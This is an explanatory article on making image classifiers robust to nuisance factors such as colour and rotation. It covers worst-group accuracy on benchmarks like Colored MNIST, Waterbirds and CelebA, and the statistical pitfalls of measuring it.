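# Training image classifiers to ignore nuisance factors: contrastive losses, and worst-group accuracy under rotation and colour shifts

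## Nuisance factors, spurious attributes and groups

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy", or one of the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which have many numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled images. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly. A network can have high average accuracy while relying on a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and it then misclassifies images where that feature is misleading. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens instead of signs of the disease.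 A hospital with different tokens could not trust such a network, however accurate it was at the hospitals that supplied the training images.

### A digit task with two hazards

Colour and rotation are about the simplest properties that can cause trouble of this kind, and a toy problem with both is enough to define the terms. Take 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, half of them 2s and half 7s, each in red or green. The task is to tell 2 from 7. Most of the 2s happen to be red and most of the 7s green:

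| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Digit 7 | 250 | 4,750 |

95% of the images have the colour typical of their class. All the digits are nearly upright, with tilts of a few degrees that are equally common in both classes. At test time, a digit may have the other colour or be rotated by up to 45 degrees.

Shape is the core feature in this task because it is relevant to the label in every setting of interest. Colour and rotation are nuisance factors, which are properties of the input that should not change the predicted label. Colour is also a spurious attribute, because it correlates with the label in the training data, so a network can use it as a shortcut. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) make a similar distinction between "core" and "style" features, and count rotation and colour as style. They also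 showed that a style feature can badly mislead a network. They trained a small network to detect glasses in photographs of celebrities, and arranged for the training photographs with glasses to have lower image quality. Its error rate was 2% on new photographs with the same pattern, and 65% when the photographs without glasses had the lower quality instead.

Which properties count as nuisances depends on the task and can't be determined from the training images. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Rotation is not a nuisance for a network that must report which way an arrow points. A half-turn also changes a 6 into a 9, so the example here uses the digits 2 and 7 and limits rotation to 45 degrees.

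### What ordinary training rewards

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each prediction, small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average penalty over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

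Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta$ the network. Colour and rotation do not appear in the formula, so it does not push the network to rely on shape.

The network consists of an encoder and a last layer. The encoder is everything before the last layer, and it turns an image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that describes the image. The last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of those numbers, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The last layer can therefore only weight the information that the encoder puts in the embedding.

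In the digit task the rule "red means 2, green means 7" is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 training images. Shape can do better than that, so one might expect ERM to drop colour in the end. It has a reason not to. Suppose that within each class colour has nothing to do with how the digit is drawn. The odds of a 2 against a 7 are then a product:

$$\frac{P(2\mid x)}{P(7\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{shape}\mid 2)}{P(\text{shape}\mid 7)} \times \frac{P(\text{colour}\mid 2)}{P(\text{colour}\mid 7)} \times \frac{P(2)}{P(7)}$$

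Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, similarly factor classification into a core term, an attribute term and a class term. Here the class term is 1, and the colour term is 0.95/0.05 = 19 for a red digit and 1/19 for a green one. If the shape of a sloppy green 2 favours "2" by ten to one, the best prediction is still "7", because the colour favours "7" by nineteen to one. On data like the training data, a network that ignored colour would have a higher average loss. Predicting "7" becomes a poor choice only when the colours change.

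Real networks rely on colour much more than this argument requires. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits with five classes and five colours, and tested it on digits with random colours. Accuracy on the worst combination of class and colour was 94.5% when the training colours were unrelated to the classes, so the shapes are easy enough to tell apart. It fell to 85.1% when 80% of the training images had their class's colour, to 40.8% at 95%, and to zero at 99.5%. A common explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn.

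### Rotation causes a different failure

Rotation, by contrast, does not help a network guess the label, because tilts are equally common among 2s and 7s and the corresponding factor in the odds is therefore 1. However, the training loss has no terms for digits at 40 degrees, so two networks with the same training loss can behave quite differently on them.

*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) shows how fast accuracy can fall when a network trained only on upright images is tested on rotated ones. The experiment used ten classes of computer-rendered digits and a small vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and learns a vector for each patch position). The network classified 66.3% of test digits correctly at 15 degrees, 34.4% at 30 and 12.0% at 45. At 90 degrees it reached 3.0%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. A different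 way of encoding patch positions raised accuracy to 86.2% at 15 degrees and 31.5% at 45, but this did not make up for the lack of rotated training images.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear way to separate the two problems. The joint distribution of label $y$ and nuisance factor $a$ can be written as $p(y \mid a)\,p(a)$. In a correlation shift, $p(y \mid a)$ changes between training and test, as when red indicates the digit 2 in training but not at test. In a coverage shift, $p(a)$ changes, as when tilts of 40 degrees are rare or absent in training but common at test. Names for these shifts vary. Wiles and colleagues split coverage shift into "low-data drift" for rare values and "unseen data shift" for absent ones, while *OoD-Bench* (2021) contrasts correlation shift with "diversity shift", where one dataset contains values that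 the other lacks.

The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A training method can give more weight to the digit task's 500 training images in the untypical colour, but it can't do the same for digits at 40 degrees because the training set has none. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found consistent gains on the worst group under spurious correlations, but none where the test set contained attribute values missing from training. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. In their comparison of 26 methods, one that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others. Part of the difference may be that they measured accuracy over a whole test set in which all attribute values were equally common, rather than accuracy on the worst group.

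### Both problems in one dataset

A green 2 rotated by 40 degrees combines a spurious correlation with a coverage shift. Jeon and colleagues built datasets that also combine the two, for instance by tying an object's shape to its colour while leaving some background colours out of training. The spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding a coverage shift barely lowered accuracy further. Only 1% of the training images broke the spurious correlations, so accuracy may already have been too low to fall much more.

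Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found both problems in radar images of 40 vehicle models. The background was a shortcut, since a network still named the right model 63.3% of the time after Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, against 2.5% by chance. Another network, trained on full images from two simple scenes, scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes but 22.8% in three new ones. Cutting away most of the surroundings raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Presumably the change of scene also alters how the vehicle itself appears in radar images, or the strip of ground left around it still misleads the network.

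Changes in viewing angle separately reduced accuracy on the same dataset. Networks trained on images from a single downward angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. They averaged 58% when the test angle differed by 15 degrees, 39% when it differed by 30 degrees, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees. Every class had the same angle in training, so the networks could not have used the angle as a shortcut. Accuracy fell because the training images did not cover the other angles. All of these radar figures are averages over test images, and accuracy will have been lower for some vehicle models.

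### Groups and the two losses

To see which kinds of images a classifier gets wrong more often, one has to measure its accuracy on each group separately. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the nuisance factor, such as "digit 2 in red". The digit task has four groups, one for each cell of the table above. Group labels are annotations that record the nuisance value of each example, and not every dataset has them.

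Let $P$ be the distribution of the data and $P_g$ the distribution within group $g = (y, a)$. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use the same two quantities:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

$$L_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

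The average loss weights each group by its share of the data, while the worst-group loss is the largest expected loss within any group. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the rule that uses only colour has loss 0 on red 2s and green 7s and loss 1 on green 2s and red 7s. On data with the training proportions, its average loss is 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, which makes it look like a good classifier. On a test set with equal groups, its average loss is 0.5. Its worst-group loss is 1 in both cases.

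Sagawa and colleagues point out that the worst-group loss is also the highest average loss on any mixture of the groups, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in how common the groups are, which in the digit task includes any change in the link between colour and class. It does not protect against changes within a group. If the red 2s drawn from $P_g$ are all upright, the worst-group loss does not measure how well the model classifies red 2s rotated by 40 degrees. Detecting a failure on those images requires groups defined by ranges of angle, with test images in each.

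The expectations in these formulas are over new images, and averages over training images estimate them poorly. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group of bird type and background. On test images, their average accuracy was 97.3% and their worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The networks had fitted the few exceptional training images but learned nothing from them that applied to new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that training accuracy on minority groups is often perfect, while validation and test accuracy on those groups is poor.

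### Invariant predictions and invariant embeddings

The goal in the digit task is a network whose answer stays put when only the colour changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this exact. Let $X(z)$ be the image as it would have been with the nuisance factor set to $z$ and all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'$$

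apart from cases of probability zero. Invariance alone is cheap: a network that answers "2" to everything has it, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. It has to come together with accuracy.

The same condition can apply to the encoder $h$, as $h(X(z)) = h(X(z'))$. An invariant embedding guarantees an invariant prediction, because the last layer takes only the embedding as input, but a prediction can be invariant without an invariant embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, and the last layer gives the colour number a weight of zero. Recolouring a digit then changes its embedding but not the prediction. More generally, if the last layer has weight matrix $W$, the prediction is invariant as long as $W(h(X(z)) - h(X(z'))) = 0$.

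Something close to this happens in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues found that on five-class coloured digits with a 95% correlation, ERM embeddings depended heavily on colour. On digits generated the same way, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on held-out images with random colours, without changing the ERM encoder. Accuracy on the worst combination of class and colour rose from 40.8% to 91.6%. That is not strict invariance, but it is close to the 94.5% achieved by a network trained on data without the correlation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

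*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) measures an embedding's invariance by the mutual information between the embedding and the nuisance factor, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This works well for the clutter that partly covers the digits in that experiment, but it can mislead when the attribute is spurious. An embedding that held only shape would still let an observer guess the colour of 95% of the digits in the training set, because 2s are mostly red. Invariance therefore has to be measured within each class. For tasks like this one, where the label determines what the image looks like, Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor gives the same distribution of outputs for red 2s as for green 2s. Passing that check is necessary but not sufficient, since a network could change its answer on individual digits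 when their colour changes and still produce the same overall mix.

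## Building the test and computing worst-group accuracy

Measuring worst-group accuracy takes seven steps. In the task of telling 2 from 7, they look like this:

1. Name the nuisance factors: colour and rotation.
2. Choose the values to test. Colour has two, red and green. Rotation is continuous, so it needs ranges, for instance 15 to 45 degrees anticlockwise, within 15 degrees of upright, and 15 to 45 degrees clockwise.
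3. Form one group for each combination of label and nuisance values. Two digits, two colours and three ranges of tilt give 12 groups.
4. Collect or synthesise enough test images in every group.
5. Compute the accuracy in each group.
6. Take the lowest of the 12 accuracies.
7. Report how uncertain that number is.

If group $g$ has $n_g$ test images, steps 5 and 6 are

$$\hat a_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \hat a_{\text{wg}} = \min_g \hat a_g$$

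where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. Since the minimum ignores how common each group is, the test set need not have the training proportions, and usually it shouldn't. A test set of 1,000 digits in the training proportions would contain only 25 green 2s, and the three ranges of tilt would divide those further.

Colour groups are simple to synthesise by painting every test digit once in red and once in green. The two groups then contain the same shapes, so a gap in accuracy between them must come from the colour. But the copies do not count as extra samples of handwriting, which matters for the statistics below.

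### Two tests called Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the name of several datasets made by colouring MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the two-colour version in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green according to its label after the flip, but reversed the colour in 20% of cases in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set. Because of the flips, shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, while colour does so 80% or 90% of the time in training. A network that minimises its training error will therefore rely more on colour than on shape.

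Label and colour define four groups. If the labels are equally common, each of the two groups whose colour disagrees with the label makes up 10% of the first training set, 5% of the second and 45% of the test set. Arjovsky and colleagues reported average accuracy on this test set, where a rule that uses only colour scores 10%. Because of the label flips, the shape points to the wrong label for about a quarter of the images in every group, so no classifier can reliably score above 75% in its worst group, and a score of 73% is close to the limit.

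*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant with a single training set of 30,000 images, where colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases. The 10,000 validation images, used to choose settings, have both colours equally often in each class. The 20,000 test images reverse the training correlation. For one class, the paper gives the red-to-green ratio in the test set as 0:1, which would leave one of the four groups empty. This is presumably a misprint for 9:1, but the paper has no table of test images per group to confirm it.

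Zhang and colleagues' five-colour version of MNIST has five classes of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and no flipped labels. Each class has its own colour, which 99.5% of its training images share. The validation and test images get one of the five colours at random. This makes 25 groups, one for each pair of class and colour, and each has about 400 of the 10,000 test images (4%). In the training set, by contrast, only about 240 of the 48,000 images differ from their class's usual colour, so each of the 20 groups with an unusual colour has about 12 training images.

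Anyone rebuilding this test should check the colours. Zhang and colleagues call the colour of 8 and 9 purple, but the code they list for it (#ff0018) is a red almost identical to the colour of 0 and 1 (#ff0000). If a network can't distinguish the two colours, the groups "0 or 1 in purple" and "8 or 9 in red" don't test whether it ignores colour.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by combining birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background.

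CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Nobody arranged this correlation, and it is lopsided. People with other hair colours are split about evenly between men and women, but only 6% of the blond people are men, so the dataset has three large groups and one small one. Jo and colleagues list the number of images in each group:

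| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 |
| CelebA | Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 |
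| CelebA | Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 |
| CelebA | Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half the birds of each type on land and half on water. If the 5,794 test images had the training proportions, only about 68 would show waterbirds on land. With the balanced split, about 640 do. They could balance the sets because they made the images themselves. Nobody can generate more blond men for CelebA in the same way, but researchers can still choose how to split the images between training and testing. For a text dataset, Sagawa and colleagues used 50% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, instead of the usual 90%, 5% and 5%, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups.

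A balanced test set has different group shares from the training set, so the average accuracy depends on which shares are used as weights. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. For example, a classifier might have 99% accuracy on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water, 60% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 97% when weighted by the training shares, but 87% as a plain average over the test images. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% in both cases.

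Published averages differ by about this much. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an average accuracy of 84.1% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 97.3%. But the worst-group accuracy it cites is about 9 points higher than theirs, so different weights in the average probably explain much of the gap. Park and colleagues also took figures for other methods from other papers, so the averages in a single column may not all use the same weights.

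### Rotation: ranges, grids and borders

A wide range of tilt can hide a few angles at which the network fails, because accuracy is averaged over the range, while narrow ranges create more groups with fewer images in each. Some researchers test a few fixed angles instead. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained on 0 and 60 degrees only, then rotated each test image clockwise by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees.

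A search grid covers the angles more densely and can include small shifts. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. A rotation by $\theta$ and a shift by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ move the pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}$$

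The grid combines 31 rotation angles, 2 degrees apart, with five shifts along each of the two axes, giving 31 × 25 = 775 versions of every image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same grid in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* and compared it with one with 7,500 versions per image. The finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly.

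A weaker search can miss most of the failures. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network fails often do not form one continuous range, so testing the two extremes is not enough. They also compared search methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training classified 2.8% of the images correctly in all 775 versions. Trying only ten random versions per image raised the estimate to 20.1%, and a search that followed the gradient of the loss from a random starting point raised it to 62.7%.

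Rotating a digital image usually also blurs it slightly. Most pixels land between grid positions, so the software has to interpolate, and the usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Unrotated images don't have this blur, so a network may lose accuracy on rotated images partly because they are less sharp. A simple check is to measure accuracy on images that have been rotated and then rotated back, which leaves them upright but blurred.

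Rotation also pushes parts of the image out of the frame and leaves empty corners that need filling. Black corners are invisible around a digit on a black background but conspicuous in a photograph. To test whether lost content explained the failures, Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin to the images before rotating them, so that nothing left the frame. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with this margin still classified only 6.6% of them correctly in every version, so cropping was not the main cause. They also tried filling the corners with a mirror image of the picture. Accuracy dropped considerably when training and test images had different fillings, so the filling is itself a nuisance factor. Choosing one of the two fillings at random for each training image roughly matched the better of the two results.

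### Worst group and worst case per image

With several versions of each image, "worst case" can mean two things. Suppose a network sees three images at three angles and misreads each image at a different angle:

| | 30° left | Upright | 30° right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | wrong | right | right |
| Image B | right | wrong | right |
| Image C | right | right | wrong |

Accuracy is 67% at every angle, so it is also 67% at the worst angle. But no image is read correctly at all three angles, so the per-image worst-case accuracy is 0%. Let $c_{it}$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly in version $t$, and 0 otherwise. The two quantities are

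$$A_{\text{angle}} = \min_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c_{it}, \qquad A_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_t c_{it}$$

and $A_{\text{image}}$ can never exceed $A_{\text{angle}}$. They are equal only if there is one angle at which the network misreads every image that it misreads anywhere. Otherwise the gap can be very large. If each of 775 versions is wrong for 1% of the images, per-image worst-case accuracy can lie anywhere between 0% and 99%. It also falls, or at best stays the same, as the search adds versions, so a figure for five angles is not comparable with one for 775 versions.

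The right measure depends on the use. A machine that photographs each parcel once, at whatever angle it lies, needs good accuracy at every angle. Per-image worst-case accuracy is better if someone can turn the object on purpose to fool the network, or if every frame of a video has to be classified correctly. But it is still an average over images, so it can hide poor accuracy on one group. In the digit task, it would make sense to compute it separately for green 2s, red 2s, green 7s and red 7s, and to report the lowest of the four.

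The rotation studies report different measures of accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues give average accuracy under random rotations and shifts, as well as per-image worst-case accuracy over the grid. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml report per-image worst-case accuracy, which they call "grid accuracy". Wang and colleagues report it over their five angles as "robustness", but don't give the accuracy at each angle. The experiment on positional encoding in the previous section did give the accuracy at each angle. None of the four studies reports its main results by both label and angle, so they don't show worst-group accuracy.

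Wang and colleagues also propose an invariance score. For each rotated image, they find the images of the same class with the most similar network outputs and measure what share of them are rotations of the same original. In their experiments, networks with high per-image worst-case accuracy did not always have a high invariance score, and vice versa.

### Why the lowest score comes out too low

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 25 groups, and each group has 400 test images, as in the five-colour test. The measured accuracy of a group depends on which images happen to be in the test set. Its standard error is

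$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. Some of the 25 groups will score above 80% and some below, and step 6 picks the lowest. With 25 independent and roughly normal estimates, the lowest is on average 1.97 standard errors below the true value. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore 80 − 1.97 × 2, or about 76%, although no group has a true accuracy below 80%.

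This bias is never upward, since the expected value of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat a_g\right] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\left[\hat a_g\right] = \min_g a_g$$

The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger. If true accuracy is 80% in every group, the expected minimum is about 78% for 4 groups of 400 images and about 72% for 25 groups of 100. Reducing the bias to 1 point with 25 groups takes about 6,200 images per group. The bias is smaller if the groups contain recoloured copies of the same digits, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

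If one group is much worse than the rest, there is hardly any bias, because the same group comes last every time. This difference in bias can reverse a comparison between classifiers. For example, the classifier with 80% accuracy in all 25 groups has a higher true worst-group accuracy than one with 77% in one group and 95% in the other 24. But the measured worst-group accuracy will average about 76% for the first and about 77% for the second.

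One remedy is to split the test images in half, find the worst group on one half, and measure that group's accuracy on the other. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's accuracy. But that group may not be the true worst one, so the estimate of worst-group accuracy can now be somewhat too high. Each half also has fewer images, which makes the estimate noisier.

### Confidence intervals

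For the accuracy of a single group, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models on subgroups, also uses. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

For 320 correct answers out of 400, the Wilson interval is 75.8% to 83.6%, close to the simpler rule of 80% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The difference matters in small groups. If a classifier gets all 20 images in a group right, the simpler rule gives 100% with no margin of error, while the lower Wilson limit is 84%.

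A confidence interval for a single group is not valid for the lowest-scoring group, because that group was chosen for its low score. In the example with 25 equal groups, the 95% Wilson interval around the lowest score misses the true value of 80% about half the time. Clinical trials have the reverse problem when analysts pick the subgroup that seems to benefit most from a treatment. In simulations for *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026), an uncorrected lower bound for the selected subgroup held in only 86.6% to 91.8% of cases, below its nominal level in every setting.

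A better approach is to compute upper and lower limits for every group, then take the lowest upper limit and the lowest lower limit. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) does this with limits 1.64 standard errors above and below each group's accuracy. The group with the lowest lower limit may not be the one with the lowest accuracy. Suppose one group has 400 images and 78% accuracy, and another has 25 images and 80% accuracy. The lower limit is 74.6% for the large group and 66.9% for the small one. The true worst-group accuracy could therefore be as low as 67%, and only more images of the small group can rule that out.

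The lowest of the groups' lower limits needs no correction for the number of groups. The truly worst group's lower limit is below its true accuracy about 95% of the time, and the lowest limit is at least as low. The upper limit does need a correction, because one group that scores low by chance can pull the minimum down. With 25 groups, the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.64 with 2.88. For a lowest score of 76% in groups of 400, the limits are 72.5% and 82.1%, a range that includes the true 80%.

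In all these formulas, $n$ is the number of different original images. Rotating each of 400 digits to 31 angles gives 12,400 images but only 400 samples of handwriting.

### Training runs

Training adds uncertainty beyond that from the test images. The random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same method can produce networks that differ a lot on rare groups. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the five-colour digits with group DRO, which concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 4.5 points for worst-group accuracy. A 95% confidence interval for mean worst-group accuracy over those three runs therefore extends about 11 points either way. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml averaged over five runs and Arjovsky and colleagues over ten.

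More seeds do not reduce the error that comes from the test images, because every run uses the same ones. If all 400 images of a group happen to be easy, the group's measured accuracy will be too high in every run. Averaging over runs does not remove the bias of the minimum either.

The order of averaging over runs and taking the minimum over groups also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues find the worst group's accuracy in each run, then average over runs. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* averages each group's accuracy over three models, then takes the lowest average. Averaging first gives a higher number whenever different groups come last in different runs. It measures the method's average accuracy on one fixed group, while taking the minimum first measures how accurate a single trained network is likely to be on its own worst group.

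### Very small groups

Measuring an accuracy near 80% with a margin of 3 points either way takes about 680 images, and few real datasets have that many in every group. The 182 blond men in the CelebA validation set give a margin of about 6 points. The best remedy is more images, whether new, synthetic or moved from the training set. The tester can also merge neighbouring groups, such as two adjacent ranges of tilt, but should decide this before seeing the scores. Otherwise it is easy to merge a failing group into a good one.

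The variance of a small group is hard to estimate from that group alone, as the example with 20 correct answers shows, so pooling the variance estimate across groups helps with the intervals. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) compared methods on medical data from people with diabetes. Intervals with a separate variance estimate for each group contained the true value too rarely, while those with an estimate pooled over all groups had close to the intended coverage.

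*meval* lets users set a minimum group size and excludes smaller groups. This prevents a group of five images from determining the result, but rare groups are often the ones on which a classifier fails. A report that uses such a threshold should list the excluded groups with raw counts, such as "3 of 5 correct", and call the result the worst accuracy among the groups that met the minimum size.

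## How a rising average can hide a failing group

Average accuracy is a weighted sum of group accuracies. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test images and the classifier has accuracy $a_g$ on it, then

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

A group with a small share barely moves the average, however badly the classifier does on it. Take a test set with two groups, one with 95% of the images and one with 5%, and two classifiers:

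| | Common group (95%) | Rare group (5%) | Average | Average with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 60% | 95.15% | 78.5% |
| Model B | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |

Replacing A with B raises average accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers the worst group's accuracy by 20 points. The average rises because the common group, which gains 2 points, has 19 times as many images as the rare group. On a test set with equal groups, A's average is 9 points higher. The two models tie when the rare group makes up one eleventh of the images, about 9%, so B has the higher average only when the rare group's share is smaller than that.

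The formula also implies that if the average accuracy is $A$, the accuracy on a group with share $w$ is at least $1 - (1-A)/w$, or zero if that is negative. For a group with a 5% share, an average of 99% guarantees at least 80% accuracy, but if the average is 95%, the group's accuracy could be zero. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA validation images, so a classifier could get them all wrong and still average 99%.

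### Ordinary training on the standard benchmarks

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% for ERM on Waterbirds, but only 62.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, the hair-colour classifier averaged 94.9% but scored 47.7% on its worst group, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 97.3% average presumably weights each group by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues' average does. It can't be a plain average over the test images, because every group makes up at least 11% of them, and the worst group's errors alone would pull such an average below 96%.

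Other measurements of ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds are somewhat higher. Yang and colleagues got 69.1% (and 57.6% on CelebA), and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives 74.9%, with an average of 93.6%. In the latter paper, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% when the training set had no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. This time the failure was clear from the average too, which fell to 68.4% because those two groups make up half of the test set.

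The choice of pretrained network matters even more. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) used four pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ERM and from 63% to 95% with methods designed to protect the worst group. These ranges exclude the 33 of 200 runs that fell below a minimum accuracy set for their training method.

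### Rotation: the ranking flips

Accuracy averaged over angles is also a weighted sum. If a tester tries every whole degree of a full circle, a 20-degree range in which the network fails makes up only 5.6% of the average. Per-image worst-case accuracy reflects the failure in full, because an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle tested.

Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, compared the two measures on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, in several ways and tested it at all 360 angles. The figures are means over five runs:

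| Training | Unrotated images | Average over angles | Correct at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Random rotations (augmentation) | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| Worst of ten rotations (adversarial) | 69.3% | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Originals plus worst of ten | 91.2% | 68.4% | 17.2% |
| Worst of ten, with a KL penalty | 72.3% | 70.3% | 51.1% |
| Orbit mapping, no augmentation | 88.0% | 84.1% | 68.6% |
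| Orbit mapping and random rotations | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

Adversarial training draws ten random rotations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The KL penalty is an extra loss term that grows with the difference between the network's output probabilities for the original image and the rotated one.

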